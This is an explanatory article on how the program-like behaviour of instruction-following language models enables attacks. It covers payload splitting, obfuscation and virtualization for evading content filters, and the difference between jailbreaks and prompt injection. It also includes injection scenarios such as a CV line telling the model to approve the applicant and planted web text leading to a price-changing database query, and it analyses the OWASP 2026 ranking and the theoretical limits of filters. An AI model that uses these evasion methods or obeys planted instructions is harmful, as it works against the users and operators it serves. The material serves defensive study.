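# Exploiting the program-like behaviour of instruction-following language models: vulnerability classes and the publication of attack research

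## How an instruction-following model behaves like a program

A language model is software that continues text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next and adding it. Most of the models people now use have had further training to carry out requests written in ordinary language, such as summarising a contract, drafting an email or writing a database query. These instruction-following models will also follow a small program written in prose, one that stores a value under a name, uses it later and chooses what to do based on a condition. This matters for security because people can use the program-like behaviour to obtain text that a provider meant to block, and because many applications run the code, queries and commands that models write. Research on these weaknesses helps both defenders and attackers, which raises the question of how much of it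 to publish.

This further training is called instruction tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), early large models learned only to predict the next token and had no explicit interface for instructions. An untuned model given a question may continue with more questions, as if completing a quiz sheet. Developers therefore trained models on pairs of instructions and responses so that they would answer. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) uses the term for both supervised training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning from feedback.

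Models need surprisingly little instruction tuning to follow instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt (2024) trained models on responses alone, without the matching instructions, and they still followed instructions. Models trained only on instructions about poetry or similar topics also wrote recipes when asked. These results suggest that the ability is largely present before tuning. If so, it probably does not sit in a separate part that a developer could remove while keeping the rest of the model useful.

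### The four operations

In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) identified four things that both instruction-following models and ordinary programs do. Both join strings (runs of characters), assign values to variables, follow steps in sequence, and branch (take one path or another depending on a condition). The paper appeared as a preprint in February 2023 and in the 2024 proceedings of the IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops.

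In one harmless example, a prompt stores the opening of a request for a Twitter thread in one variable and the topic, inflation, in another. It then tells the model to write out the two joined together and answer the result. ChatGPT wrote out the complete request and then the thread. A second prompt adds branching. It stores a new topic, the price of eggs, and the opening of a request for a Reddit post. If the topic mentions eggs, the model is to join and answer this new pair, and otherwise it is to use the first pair.

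ChatGPT assembled the request it answered, which appears nowhere in the prompt as a continuous sentence, so software that scans the prompt for that sentence will not find it. This is why these four modest abilities interest people who study content safeguards, the filters and refusal training that keep a model from producing certain material. Kang and colleagues used these abilities to build several attacks and got past OpenAI's safeguards of the time.

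They compared the four operations to return-oriented programming, a technique for attacking conventional software in which the attacker chains together short pieces of code, called gadgets, already in the computer's memory. The comparison is good but inexact. In return-oriented programming, the attacker must first seize control of the program's call stack, the record of which instruction to return to next. Attacking a language model doesn't require this step, because its developers trained it to carry out the instructions in a prompt.

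A model also differs from a processor in that it does not run its gadgets exactly. An interpreter, such as a shell, a database engine, a browser or a Python runtime, executes what it receives, whereas a model produces the text that a correct execution would probably have produced, and sometimes makes mistakes. *CodeReasoner* (2025) traces 47 of 50 failures to mistakes in stepping through code. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) on 427 pieces of code, with twelve inputs each. The models predicted the outcome correctly in 85 to 98 per cent of cases. Their errors included wrong arithmetic, skipped statements and taking the wrong branch.

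Length makes things harder. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, supplied models with a dictionary that attached a number to each of a set of common words, then named words one after another and asked for the running total. Suppose a model gets each step right with a fixed probability *p* and never corrects itself. The number of steps it can complete without a slip half the time is then

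*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*),

which comes to about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and about 693 at 99.9 per cent. In the experiments *p* did not stay fixed. Models that answered without intermediate reasoning made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes stood in the conversation. With reasoning, that effect went away and the runs grew much longer. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not manage four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

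Developers can also train this skill directly. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small, 7-billion-parameter model on prose descriptions of real program runs. The model then scored 75.5 at predicting the output of short Python functions, compared with 48.5 for the same base model trained without the descriptions.

The model's remaining imprecision does little to stop attacks from evading a filter, because the prompts that Kang and colleagues used only require the model to join a few strings and check at most one condition. ChatGPT could do that in early 2023.

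### Simulated and real execution

A chat model told to act as a Linux computer and delete a folder will print what such a computer would print, but no folder is deleted. The result of this simulated execution is text, and any harm it does comes through people who read it, believe it or send it on. If an application passes the model's output to a real shell, however, the same text deletes a real folder.

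People easily confuse a simulated run with a real one, partly because a good simulation looks just like a record of a real run. The difference lies in the software around the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its documentation for developers who build on Claude models, states that the "model never runs anything on its own". The application sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model never receives the code behind the tools. To use one, it emits a structured request. The application's code extracts the inputs, runs the operation and sends back the result, and the model continues, possibly with another request.

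Anthropic's own servers run some tools, including web search and a code sandbox. They may run several operations before the application receives a response, so a developer who relies on these tools often learns only afterwards what ran.

The harm that unchecked model output can cause depends on where the application sends it. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues software security guidance, describes the common cases. In a shell, unchecked output can let an attacker run commands on the server. It can also run as a script in another user's browser, or become a database query that the developer never intended. An application that builds file paths from model output may open files outside its intended folder.

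One task can mix simulation and real execution. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a short fingerprint, through 196 dependent calls to small tools. Ordinary code did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from each call to the next, so the program's variables existed only in the model's text. On one hosting service, 34 of 105 logged runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those were correct. Because the log includes aborted test runs, neither 21 of 34 nor 21 of 105 is a clean success rate. The result also deserves some caution because it comes from a small company's preprint. In the failures, the tools computed correctly every time on wrong numbers that the model had passed to them, so testing only the tools would not have revealed the problem.

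### One request through an application

A recruiter asks an AI recruiting assistant to score an applicant's CV against a job description and save the score. This example is adapted from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The application joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the recruiter's request and the CV into one prompt. The request then passes through six links.

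| Link | What happens there | Who may supply text | Who bears the harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The recruiter types a request | The recruiter, or anyone else with an account | Outsiders, if the user wants a scam letter; the firm, if the user wants its data |
| Prompt filter | A classifier checks the prompt and may block it | The recruiter; the applicant too, if the filter covers the CV | The target of the forbidden text; the user, if the filter blocks an honest request |
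| Model | The model continues the joined text, or refuses | Developer, recruiter and applicant together | The recruiter and the other applicants, if the CV steers the score |
| Output filter | A second classifier checks the answer | The model, under the influence of all three | Whoever reads or receives the answer |
| Application code | The code extracts the score and builds a database command | The model | The firm that runs the application |
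| Interpreter or tool | The database engine executes the command | Whoever shaped the command | The firm, and the people whose records it holds |

The two filters and the model's trained refusals, the three content safeguards that Kang and colleagues described, all deal with objectionable text. A command that deletes a table of applicants contains nothing objectionable, so a filter for hate speech or fraud is not designed to stop it. The application code has to check the command later. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends before a backend function acts on it.

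A language model has no reliable way to keep commands apart from data. Database software does, because with a parameterised query the engine never interprets a supplied value as an instruction, whatever the value contains. In David C's account, the model only ever predicts the next token, and nothing inside the prompt marks the CV as material to assess and the system prompt as material to obey. Developers do put labels around the different parts, but according to Willison, research published in 2026 found that models still cannot reliably tell privileged text from untrusted text.

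NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on the output by calling tools, and feeds the results into the next prompt. Anyone who writes a web page or email that a tool fetches can therefore supply text to the model.

### Two kinds of attacker

Two kinds of people can abuse such a system. One is the malicious user, who types into it himself to get content that the provider forbids and the safeguards are meant to block, such as a convincing scam letter. The harm falls mostly on others, such as the person who gets the letter. He may also attack the operator. In one OWASP scenario, a user simply asks a chat interface for a query that deletes every table in the database.

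The third party may never open the application. He plants text in something the model will read, such as a CV or a web page, to make the model act against its user's interests. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an applicant hides a line in his CV instructing the model to approve him. In another, text on a web page causes a summarising tool to send parts of the user's conversation to the attacker's server. NIST notes that in many such cases the person harmed is the system's primary user, who has done nothing wrong. The provider cannot stop an attacker who only writes a web page by banning malicious users.

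The terms follow this division, though not everyone draws the line in the same place. A jailbreak is a prompt or method a user employs to get a model to produce what its content safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection is text, often in material the model reads, that changes what the model does against the intent of its user or operator. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. His test for prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether an application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

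Willison faulted an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* for classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection. The 2025 edition calls a jailbreak a "direct prompting attack" and reserves "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's instructions come after higher-trust ones, such as a system prompt. Because developers often supply a system prompt, the two categories overlap a good deal in practice, and a study's label alone does not show which kind of attacker the study covers.

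The remaining terms come from general computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner meant to prevent, and an exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of it. If the recruiting assistant runs any database command the model writes, it has a vulnerability, and a CV whose text makes the model write a damaging command is an exploit. A security advisory is a public record of a vulnerability in a named piece of software.

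Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it is useful to both defenders and attackers. Kang and colleagues applied the term to the models, whose fluency is as useful to a fraudster as to an honest business. The term also fits their paper, which prints attack prompts that worked at the time and explains why they worked.

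## How the vulnerabilities are classified and ranked

Kang and colleagues grouped their attack prompts by analogy with techniques for getting malicious software past a scanner. Obfuscation, such as a misspelling or an unusual synonym, works because the model can interpret far more wordings than a filter can detect. Payload splitting divides a request into pieces that look unobjectionable on their own, and relies on the model's ability to store and join strings. The prompt that assembled a request for a Twitter thread was a harmless example. Virtualization uses the model's ability to maintain an imagined setting, such as a simulated computer, in which the attacker can introduce the real request gradually.

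This scheme helps explain why a filter missed a prompt. It is less useful for comparing attacks, because one prompt can use all three techniques and the scheme doesn't cover how the attacker found the prompt. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) sorts jailbreaks separately by how the attacker searches for a working prompt and by how the prompt packages the attacker's intent. A person writing by hand and a program that revises its prompt after every refusal may arrive at the same packaging, such as a request split into fragments. A provider can slow the program down by limiting how often an account may try, but this doesn't stop a prompt that works the first time. The search also affects attack success rates, since a study that allows a hundred tries per request will usually report more successes than one that allows a single try.

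Neither scheme is much help to a programmer whose application runs what the model writes. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, sorts defects in code. Each entry describes something that a product fails to do. The entry on control characters covers a product that takes input from one component and passes it to another without neutralising characters that the second may treat as commands. CWE-78 covers a similar failure when the second component is an operating-system shell, and CWE-89 when it is a database. A programmer can use such an entry to identify which code to change, wherever the harmful text came from. Security advisories often carry a CWE number, and one study of GitHub's advisories used these numbers to sort the flaws in AI software.

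MITRE also maintains ATLAS, which classifies attackers' actions. Its tactics are the attacker's immediate aims, such as gaining access to a system or carrying data out of it, and its techniques are the ways of achieving them, including prompt injection. The attacker's goal is also central to NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy. That goal may be to make a system unavailable, corrupt its results, extract private information or, with generative models, get past the provider's restrictions on use. Both cover only attacks, so they exclude accidents such as a model deleting a database table by mistake.

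### The OWASP list

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications classifies risks to an application, whether or not an attacker is involved. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. The descriptions below summarise an account of each entry by Respan, a company that sells tools for testing agents.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
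| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data that reaches a channel nobody authorised, which may be a log or a tool call |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Tools, permissions or autonomy beyond what the task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Tampered or falsely described models, adapters and data from third parties |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Corruption of the data a model learns from or retrieves |
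| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of computing power, including bills that an attacker runs up |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong output that looks credible enough for a person or program to act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | Extraction of instructions, tool descriptions and other material not meant for users |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects text for the model |
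| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Output that reaches a browser, database, shell or other component without adequate checks |

One incident can belong under several of the ten entries because they are different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a cause, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a condition that makes other failures more damaging. OWASP draws some boundaries to limit this overlap. Respan explains that wrong output belongs under misinformation, unsafe use of output under improper output handling, and validation of model input under prompt injection.

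OWASP has had a separate list for agents since December 2025. The LLM list covers models as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers models that call tools, keep a memory between sessions and set off further consequences. Many incidents fall on the boundary between the two, and OWASP advises reading both. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the application security company Invicti, names nine outside frameworks to which an appendix maps the ten risks. They include CWE, ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy.

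### One incident, several labels

Staff at a hypothetical wholesaler use an assistant connected to the stock database. An employee asks it to list the products on a supplier's web page that the firm already stocks. Someone has planted text on the page. The task only requires reading stock levels, but the text leads the model to write a query that changes prices, and the application runs it.

| Link | Fault | CWE label | OWASP 2026 label | What someone reading only the labels may miss |
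|---|---|---|---|---|
| The application adds the page to the prompt | Nothing reliably separates the page's text from the employee's request | CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting | Prompt injection | How much damage the model could do once misled |
| The model writes the query | The model follows the page | No close match, since the application's code has not failed at this point | Prompt injection | That the model might write the same query by mistake |
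| The application sends the query to the database | No code checks that the query only reads | CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output; some analysts would choose CWE-89 | Improper output handling | That the query began with a stranger's web page |
| The database executes the query | The assistant's account can change prices, and nobody has to approve the change | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges | Excessive agency | Why the model wrote a bad query at all |

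CWE-89, SQL injection, is a natural choice for the third link because outside text has ended up in a database command. Its usual remedy, the parameterised query, fits badly because the model wrote the whole command, so there is no separate value to pass as a parameter. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers not to execute model-written SQL directly, and to use parameterised queries and strict query builders where possible. At the wholesaler, a programmer would write the stock query in advance and let the model fill in product names. The assistant would be safer but could answer fewer kinds of question.

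The CWE label on the first link can also mislead readers into thinking that a careful programmer could have neutralised the page's text, as with a database value. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs, another security company, that every mitigation for prompt injection lowers its probability but none reduces it to zero.

The label affects what the firm repairs. Investigators who record only prompt injection may spend months on filters and leave the database account's permissions unchanged. If they record only excessive agency, they will make the account read-only, which also protects the firm when the model makes a mistake without being attacked. But they may never find the planted text, and a read-only account would still allow a query that retrieves customers' addresses.

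The event would count as prompt injection through retrieved material in ATLAS and as an attack on the system's integrity in NIST's taxonomy. If the page had been harmless and the model had misread the request, neither taxonomy would have an attack to classify, but the prices would be just as wrong and the faults at the last two links would remain.

### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied only on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 OWASP also used records of 7,714 incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that these came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The project built programs to sort the records and found that 6,639 had enough detail to classify, which excluded about 14 per cent. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the total and the incidents for one quarter. Invicti,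 which quotes the OWASP document at length, gives the same figures, but OWASP (2026) mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents" in its press release.

The project leads gave the vote more weight than the data because a single noisy year of data might otherwise override what practitioners collectively believe. They considered a quarter of the weight enough for the data to move an entry by a tier where belief and evidence differ widely. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to use.

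The weights do not settle the order by themselves, because the result also depends on what OWASP averaged. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incidents. Had OWASP simply averaged positions, its score would have been at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5,

where a lower score is better. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second on both measures, would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP therefore probably combined something finer than positions, such as points. If both measures use the same scale, an entry that leads another by *L* points in the vote and trails it by *D* points in the incident record stays ahead as long as

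0.75*L* > 0.25*D*, or *L* > *D*/3.

A vulnerability with a large enough lead in the expert vote can therefore rank above another even if it trails by a much wider margin in recorded incidents. The 2026 ranking is best read as expert opinion corrected by incident data, not as independent confirmation that the experts were right.

Expert opinion is useful here because practitioners know about failures that never become public, including those they found for clients under confidentiality agreements. A vote can capture some of that knowledge, but votes also reflect habit and publicity, and the total does not show which of these produced it. Many of the people who know these systems best also sell protection for them, as do the companies whose staff OWASP quotes in support of the list in its press release. Their judgement may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to check it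 against the incident data.

An incident count shows that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, and gives a minimum for how often it has been discovered. Calculating a rate also requires an estimate of how many applications are in use and how many requests they handle. The count reflects severity only if someone weights the incidents, for example by counting a wiped database more heavily than a leaked system prompt.

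Counts also depend on what the compilers include. PyPI's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset distributed as a Python package, covers real breaches, published vulnerabilities that may never have been exploited, attacks demonstrated by researchers, and testers' findings. It also has an entry for each probe in garak, a program that scans models for weaknesses. A single incident can carry several OWASP labels. An analyst who kept only the real breaches, or allowed one label per incident, could get a different ranking from the same dataset.

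The same concern applies to misinformation, which finished seventh. OWASP found its widest disagreement here, with misinformation near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. Its rank may depend a good deal on the mix of databases, because a vulnerability database lists flaws in named software and would rarely include a model's wrong answer, while a database of AI harms readily would.

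The voters may still have underrated this risk. Invicti imagines a developer's assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer wastes three hours on it. If the assistant could also change production systems, it might act on the invented vulnerability itself. OWASP argues that a wrong answer now often leads to a wrong action, and voters who still picture a chatbot might miss this.

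### Why excessive agency rose and output handling fell

Respan reports that OWASP attributes excessive agency's rise in the ranking to agreement between the vote and the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine lists the main causes of excessive agency as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. For example, an assistant that only needs to read a mailbox may also be able to send email from it, or may send email without asking anyone. In the wholesaler's case, the autonomy was excessive, and so were the permissions, since the task did not require the ability to change prices.

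Changes in how firms use models make the rise plausible. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents with memory, tool access and file permissions had become the norm by 2026. More tools mean more ways for a mistaken or manipulated output to cause damage. Invicti wrongly calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list. It rose three places, while unbounded consumption rose four, as Citadelo, a security testing firm, notes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

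Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He argues that a system able to find and repair its own weaknesses needs a lot of agency, so restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. This is a fair objection to blanket restrictions but a weaker one to narrow restrictions, because a repair agent can have broad freedom to propose and test changes while its credentials give it access only to the systems it maintains. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity software company, points out that software can enforce permissions exactly even though the model is unpredictable.

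Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though its scope grew. It now includes control sequences that a terminal acts on, data leaks through programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output, and the insecure code that coding assistants produce at scale. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the category dropped "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe".

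That is only part of the explanation. In 2025, five entries ranked below improper output handling, and all five now rank above it. Three of them rose, which fits Patel's account. Hidden context exposure and vector and embedding weaknesses each fell one place but still ended up above output handling. Hidden context exposure had been broadened, but Invicti lists the scope of the vector entry as unchanged. The votes, the incident data or both must have lowered output handling relative to the vector entry.

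Overlap between the entries may be part of the reason. An agent that passes a model's command straight to a shell has an output-handling fault and probably too much agency, and a voter or classifier who thinks first of agents will label the problem as excessive agency. A rank of tenth across all applications is a poor guide to any particular one. A team whose application runs model-written queries or shell commands might sensibly deal with output handling first.

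### Why prompt injection ranks first with few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the gap to what it calls a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Practitioners see attempts that fail or that they stop at some expense, but an incident database does not record these, so the public count understates the risk.

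An explanation along these lines is probably true but incomplete. Organisations also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incident record. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, more injections should be getting past the model, and the defence effect can hold only if the surrounding software often contains the damage well enough that there is nothing worth reporting.

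The count would be just as low if attacks went unrecorded, even if no defence had worked. The wholesaler's employee would see a plausible list of products, and the firm might discover the wrong prices weeks later and blame a clerk. If the firm traced the prices to the web page, it could correct its own application without publishing an advisory, since no other customer uses that software. Leaks of personal data are more likely to surface because many countries require firms to report them, but the report need not mention that planted text started the leak.

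The labelling may also have lowered prompt injection's rank. An injection matters because of its outcome, which often has its own OWASP entry. If the classifiers gave each incident a single label and tended to choose the outcome, they would have counted many injections as disclosure or excessive agency. Prompt injection could then fall out of the top ten while still starting a large share of the incidents in the categories ranked above it.

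A single count cannot show a trend, so the low count does not establish Citadelo's claim that exploitation in production is becoming rarer. OWASP's statement that the public figure understates the risk does not support that claim either. Exploitation may still be rare, though. Attackers may have found easier ways to make money, such as using stolen passwords, and the experts may be ranking a danger by how hard it is to fix.

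Better records could help distinguish between these explanations. If defences are keeping the count down, organisations' private logs should show many attempts and few successes. If incidents are going unrecorded, investigators who examine a sample of applications should find successful injections that never reached a public database. The labelling explanation is the easiest to test, since OWASP could give each of its 6,639 incidents separate labels for cause and outcome, then count them again.

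## What theory says about filtering program-like requests

A prompt filter has to judge a request before the model has answered it. If the request is a small program written in prose, the objectionable text may not exist until the model has carried the program out. Kang and colleagues argued that this limits every filter that reads only prompts, however well someone builds it. The argument runs:

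1. Nobody can predict the behaviour of a sufficiently complex program except by running it.
2. An instruction-following model can emulate such programs, because it can store values, branch and carry out single operations.
3. Nobody can therefore always tell what a prompt will make the model produce without running the model.
4. A filter that reads only the prompt does not run the model, so it has a limited ability to stop attacks.

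Kang and colleagues discuss the theory of filtering in one paragraph and offer no proof. Their conclusion is also modest, because a "limited" filter might still stop nearly everything and it doesn't apply to a provider that runs the model before filtering.

### The halting problem

Step 1 rests on the halting problem, which is to determine from a program's text and input whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. Suppose such a checker existed. A second program could take any program's text, use the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own text, and then do the opposite of the prediction. When the second program is given its own text, the checker's prediction is wrong either way.

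The result also applies to filtering. If a line that prints a forbidden sentence is added to the end of a program that prints nothing, the new program prints the sentence only if the original stops. A filter that could always predict whether the sentence would be printed would therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied the theorem to content safeguards. For example, if a provider forbids malicious programs, no procedure can correctly classify every possible program as permitted or forbidden.

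These theorems concern a single procedure that must be right about every program. Many individual programs are easy to analyse, such as one that prints a single line. The prompts that Kang and colleagues used were also easy. Their attacks worked in 2023 because the model joined the strings in the prompt and the filter didn't. A filter that joined them would have seen the whole request, so undecidability (the absence of any always-correct procedure) doesn't explain why the attacks worked.

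A filter that looks for forbidden text in a prompt can fail in the same way that a scanner for foreign code fails against return-oriented programming. Attackers turned to that technique after operating systems began to refuse to execute memory set aside for data. It reuses the program's own instructions, so the scanner finds no foreign code. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, cite the technique as evidence that people can make a system compute in ways its designers never intended, but add that this doesn't establish the assumptions that an undecidability proof needs.

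### Can a prompt make a model compute anything?

Step 2 needs a model that can emulate programs of any complexity. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that such a model can exist. They worked with the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Their theorem states that there is one transformer Γ, of fixed size, such that every computable function φ has a prompt π for which

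Γ(π followed by *x*) = φ(*x*) for every input *x* on which φ is defined,

once a simple routine has read the answer off the model's output. A function is computable if some program can calculate it, and a system that can compute every such function is called Turing complete. The prompt stays the same for all inputs, so it cannot merely list the answers.

In the proof, the prompt contains a program for a simple imaginary computer. The computer has two tapes of zeros and ones and a handful of instructions, such as moving left or jumping to another instruction if a cell holds a 1. The model writes down each step and works out the current state of the tapes from this record. It needs the intermediate steps because transformers without them cannot even determine whether a string of arbitrary length contains an odd or even number of ones. A computation that takes *t* steps on a standard theoretical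 machine needs on the order of *t* log *t* written steps, a moderate increase.

The assumptions are much stronger than anything a deployed model satisfies. Qiu and colleagues built Γ by hand rather than training it on text. Its attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh earlier tokens, uses only the highest-scoring ones. Γ always picks the most likely next token, and its output can be any length. Its arithmetic is exact, and its numbers gain digits as the computation grows. Abdollahi and colleagues found, however, that deployed models make mistakes when they trace code.

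The theorem therefore removes one possible objection to step 2, that transformers are the wrong kind of machine. It leaves open whether any model people use can do what Γ does. Kang and colleagues' argument does hold for Γ, because a filter that could always tell from the prompt whether Γ would finish would solve the halting problem.

### Finite models and tolerable errors

Real models have a maximum length for prompts and answers, which removes the undecidability. The model must stop at the limit, and the number of possible prompts is finite, so a table with the right verdict for each prompt would be a perfect filter. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to machines with limited memory.

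Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. But that doesn't prove that every perfect filter must be huge. A small calculator, for example, can handle an enormous number of possible sums. Amer and colleagues likewise say that their mathematics does not show that an exact filter for a particular bounded system is unavailable or would require a lot of computation.

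Their main theorem covers models that can produce every finite string. For such a model, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. An algorithm can check an output against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action. A filter that blocks all the programs that would do so must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

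A provider might well accept these wrongly blocked outputs, since nearly all of them could be strings that nobody would ever ask for. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use and any tolerance above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one with a probability below that tolerance. The filter allows only a list of common permitted outputs and blocks everything else. Making the list requires knowing which outputs are permitted, so the result doesn't show how to build such a filter, but it does mean that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error.

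How much false alarms matter in practice depends on the application. A bank's help assistant could refuse every prompt that defines variables and few customers would notice, but the same rule would make a programming assistant useless.

Average error is also a poor guide to losses from attackers, who look for the cases the filter gets wrong. Suppose that a share α of requests comes from attackers, that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and that each such output causes a loss of at least λ. The expected loss per request is then at least ασλ. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, half of those succeed, and each success costs £10,000, the expected loss is £5 per request, even if the filter makes no mistakes on honest requests.

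### Running the model and checking the answer

A provider can also let the model answer and inspect the output before releasing it, an option Kang and colleagues allowed for. The run is sure to end because the output has a maximum length, and the provider doesn't have to predict what the model will produce. However, the provider pays for answers it then discards, and users wait longer because they can't read the text as the model writes it. With an agent, the inspection may come too late if the model has already sent an email or changed a record.

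Amer and colleagues point out that software can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it observes each action before it happens and can stop it. At the wholesaler from the previous section, such software could block every price-changing command without judging the text that led to it. It would not help if the harm lay in the wording of an email the assistant was allowed to send.

Someone who inspects text still has to recognise harm in it. If the answer is a program, the question of what the program will do returns. The answer may also be in cipher, and the second theorem of Glukhov and colleagues deals with this case. Unlike the argument from Rice's theorem, it holds for outputs of limited length. It has two conditions:

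- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as a cipher, to its own output.
- The provider counts an encoded version of a forbidden text as forbidden whenever the recipient can decode it.

Under these conditions, a filter that checks only the output, without information about which ciphers the user knows, must permit everything or nothing. For any harmless-looking answer, such as a sentence about the weather, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer, and the user may know how to reverse it. The filter must therefore block that answer and, for the same reason, every other one.

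The logic is sound, but the result depends mostly on the second condition. A user who decides that a sentence about the weather stands for one particular forbidden text must already have that text, and learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a transformation that works without knowing the answer in advance. The output of a strong cipher usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can refuse, though this also blocks some legitimate encoded data. The theorem does not cover a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together.

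The first condition was doubtful in 2023, because models made mistakes when they transformed text. It is easier to meet now that many models can use a code interpreter to do the transformation. The theorem does not conflict with the perfect filter that Amer and colleagues say is possible for bounded outputs, because their policy is a fixed set of strings, while the policy in *LLM Censorship* depends on what the reader can decode.

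Some misuse would get past even a filter that classified every answer correctly. In what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompting, a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then assembles them. A filter that checks one conversation at a time has nothing to block, because no single answer is objectionable. The method is limited a good deal by the need to know how the pieces fit together, since a model that supplies only the letters of the alphabet, for example, has not revealed a secret. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, and should not expect better classifiers to solve it.

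### When the filter is weaker than the model

Undecidability does not apply to real systems, but the difference in computing effort between filter and model remains. Providers want the filter to use much less computation than the model because it has to examine every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, attackers can easily produce prompts that draw harmful answers and that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

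The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors running in parallel. A powerful model has time to solve the puzzle, but a lightweight filter cannot detect that there is one.

A related result covers the filtering of outputs. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

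Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but add that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later turned into real attacks. Their conclusion that no filter outside a model can make it safe goes further than their theorems, which prove that certain specially built models exist but not that ordinary training produces them. A provider could use a filter as powerful as the model, but would then have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy.

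A weaker version of Kang and colleagues' conclusion still holds for models trained in the usual way. Nobody has a general guarantee that a filter using much less computation than the model will catch every harmful prompt and pass every harmless one. Experiments, such as those Kang and colleagues ran on OpenAI's filters, are needed to measure how many harmful prompts a filter misses.

### Instructions and data in one stream

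Prompt injection raises a separate difficulty for filters that judge content. "Approve this candidate" is a legitimate instruction from a recruiter but an attack if the candidate has hidden it in a CV. The words are identical and harmless in themselves, so the filter cannot tell whether the model should obey them.

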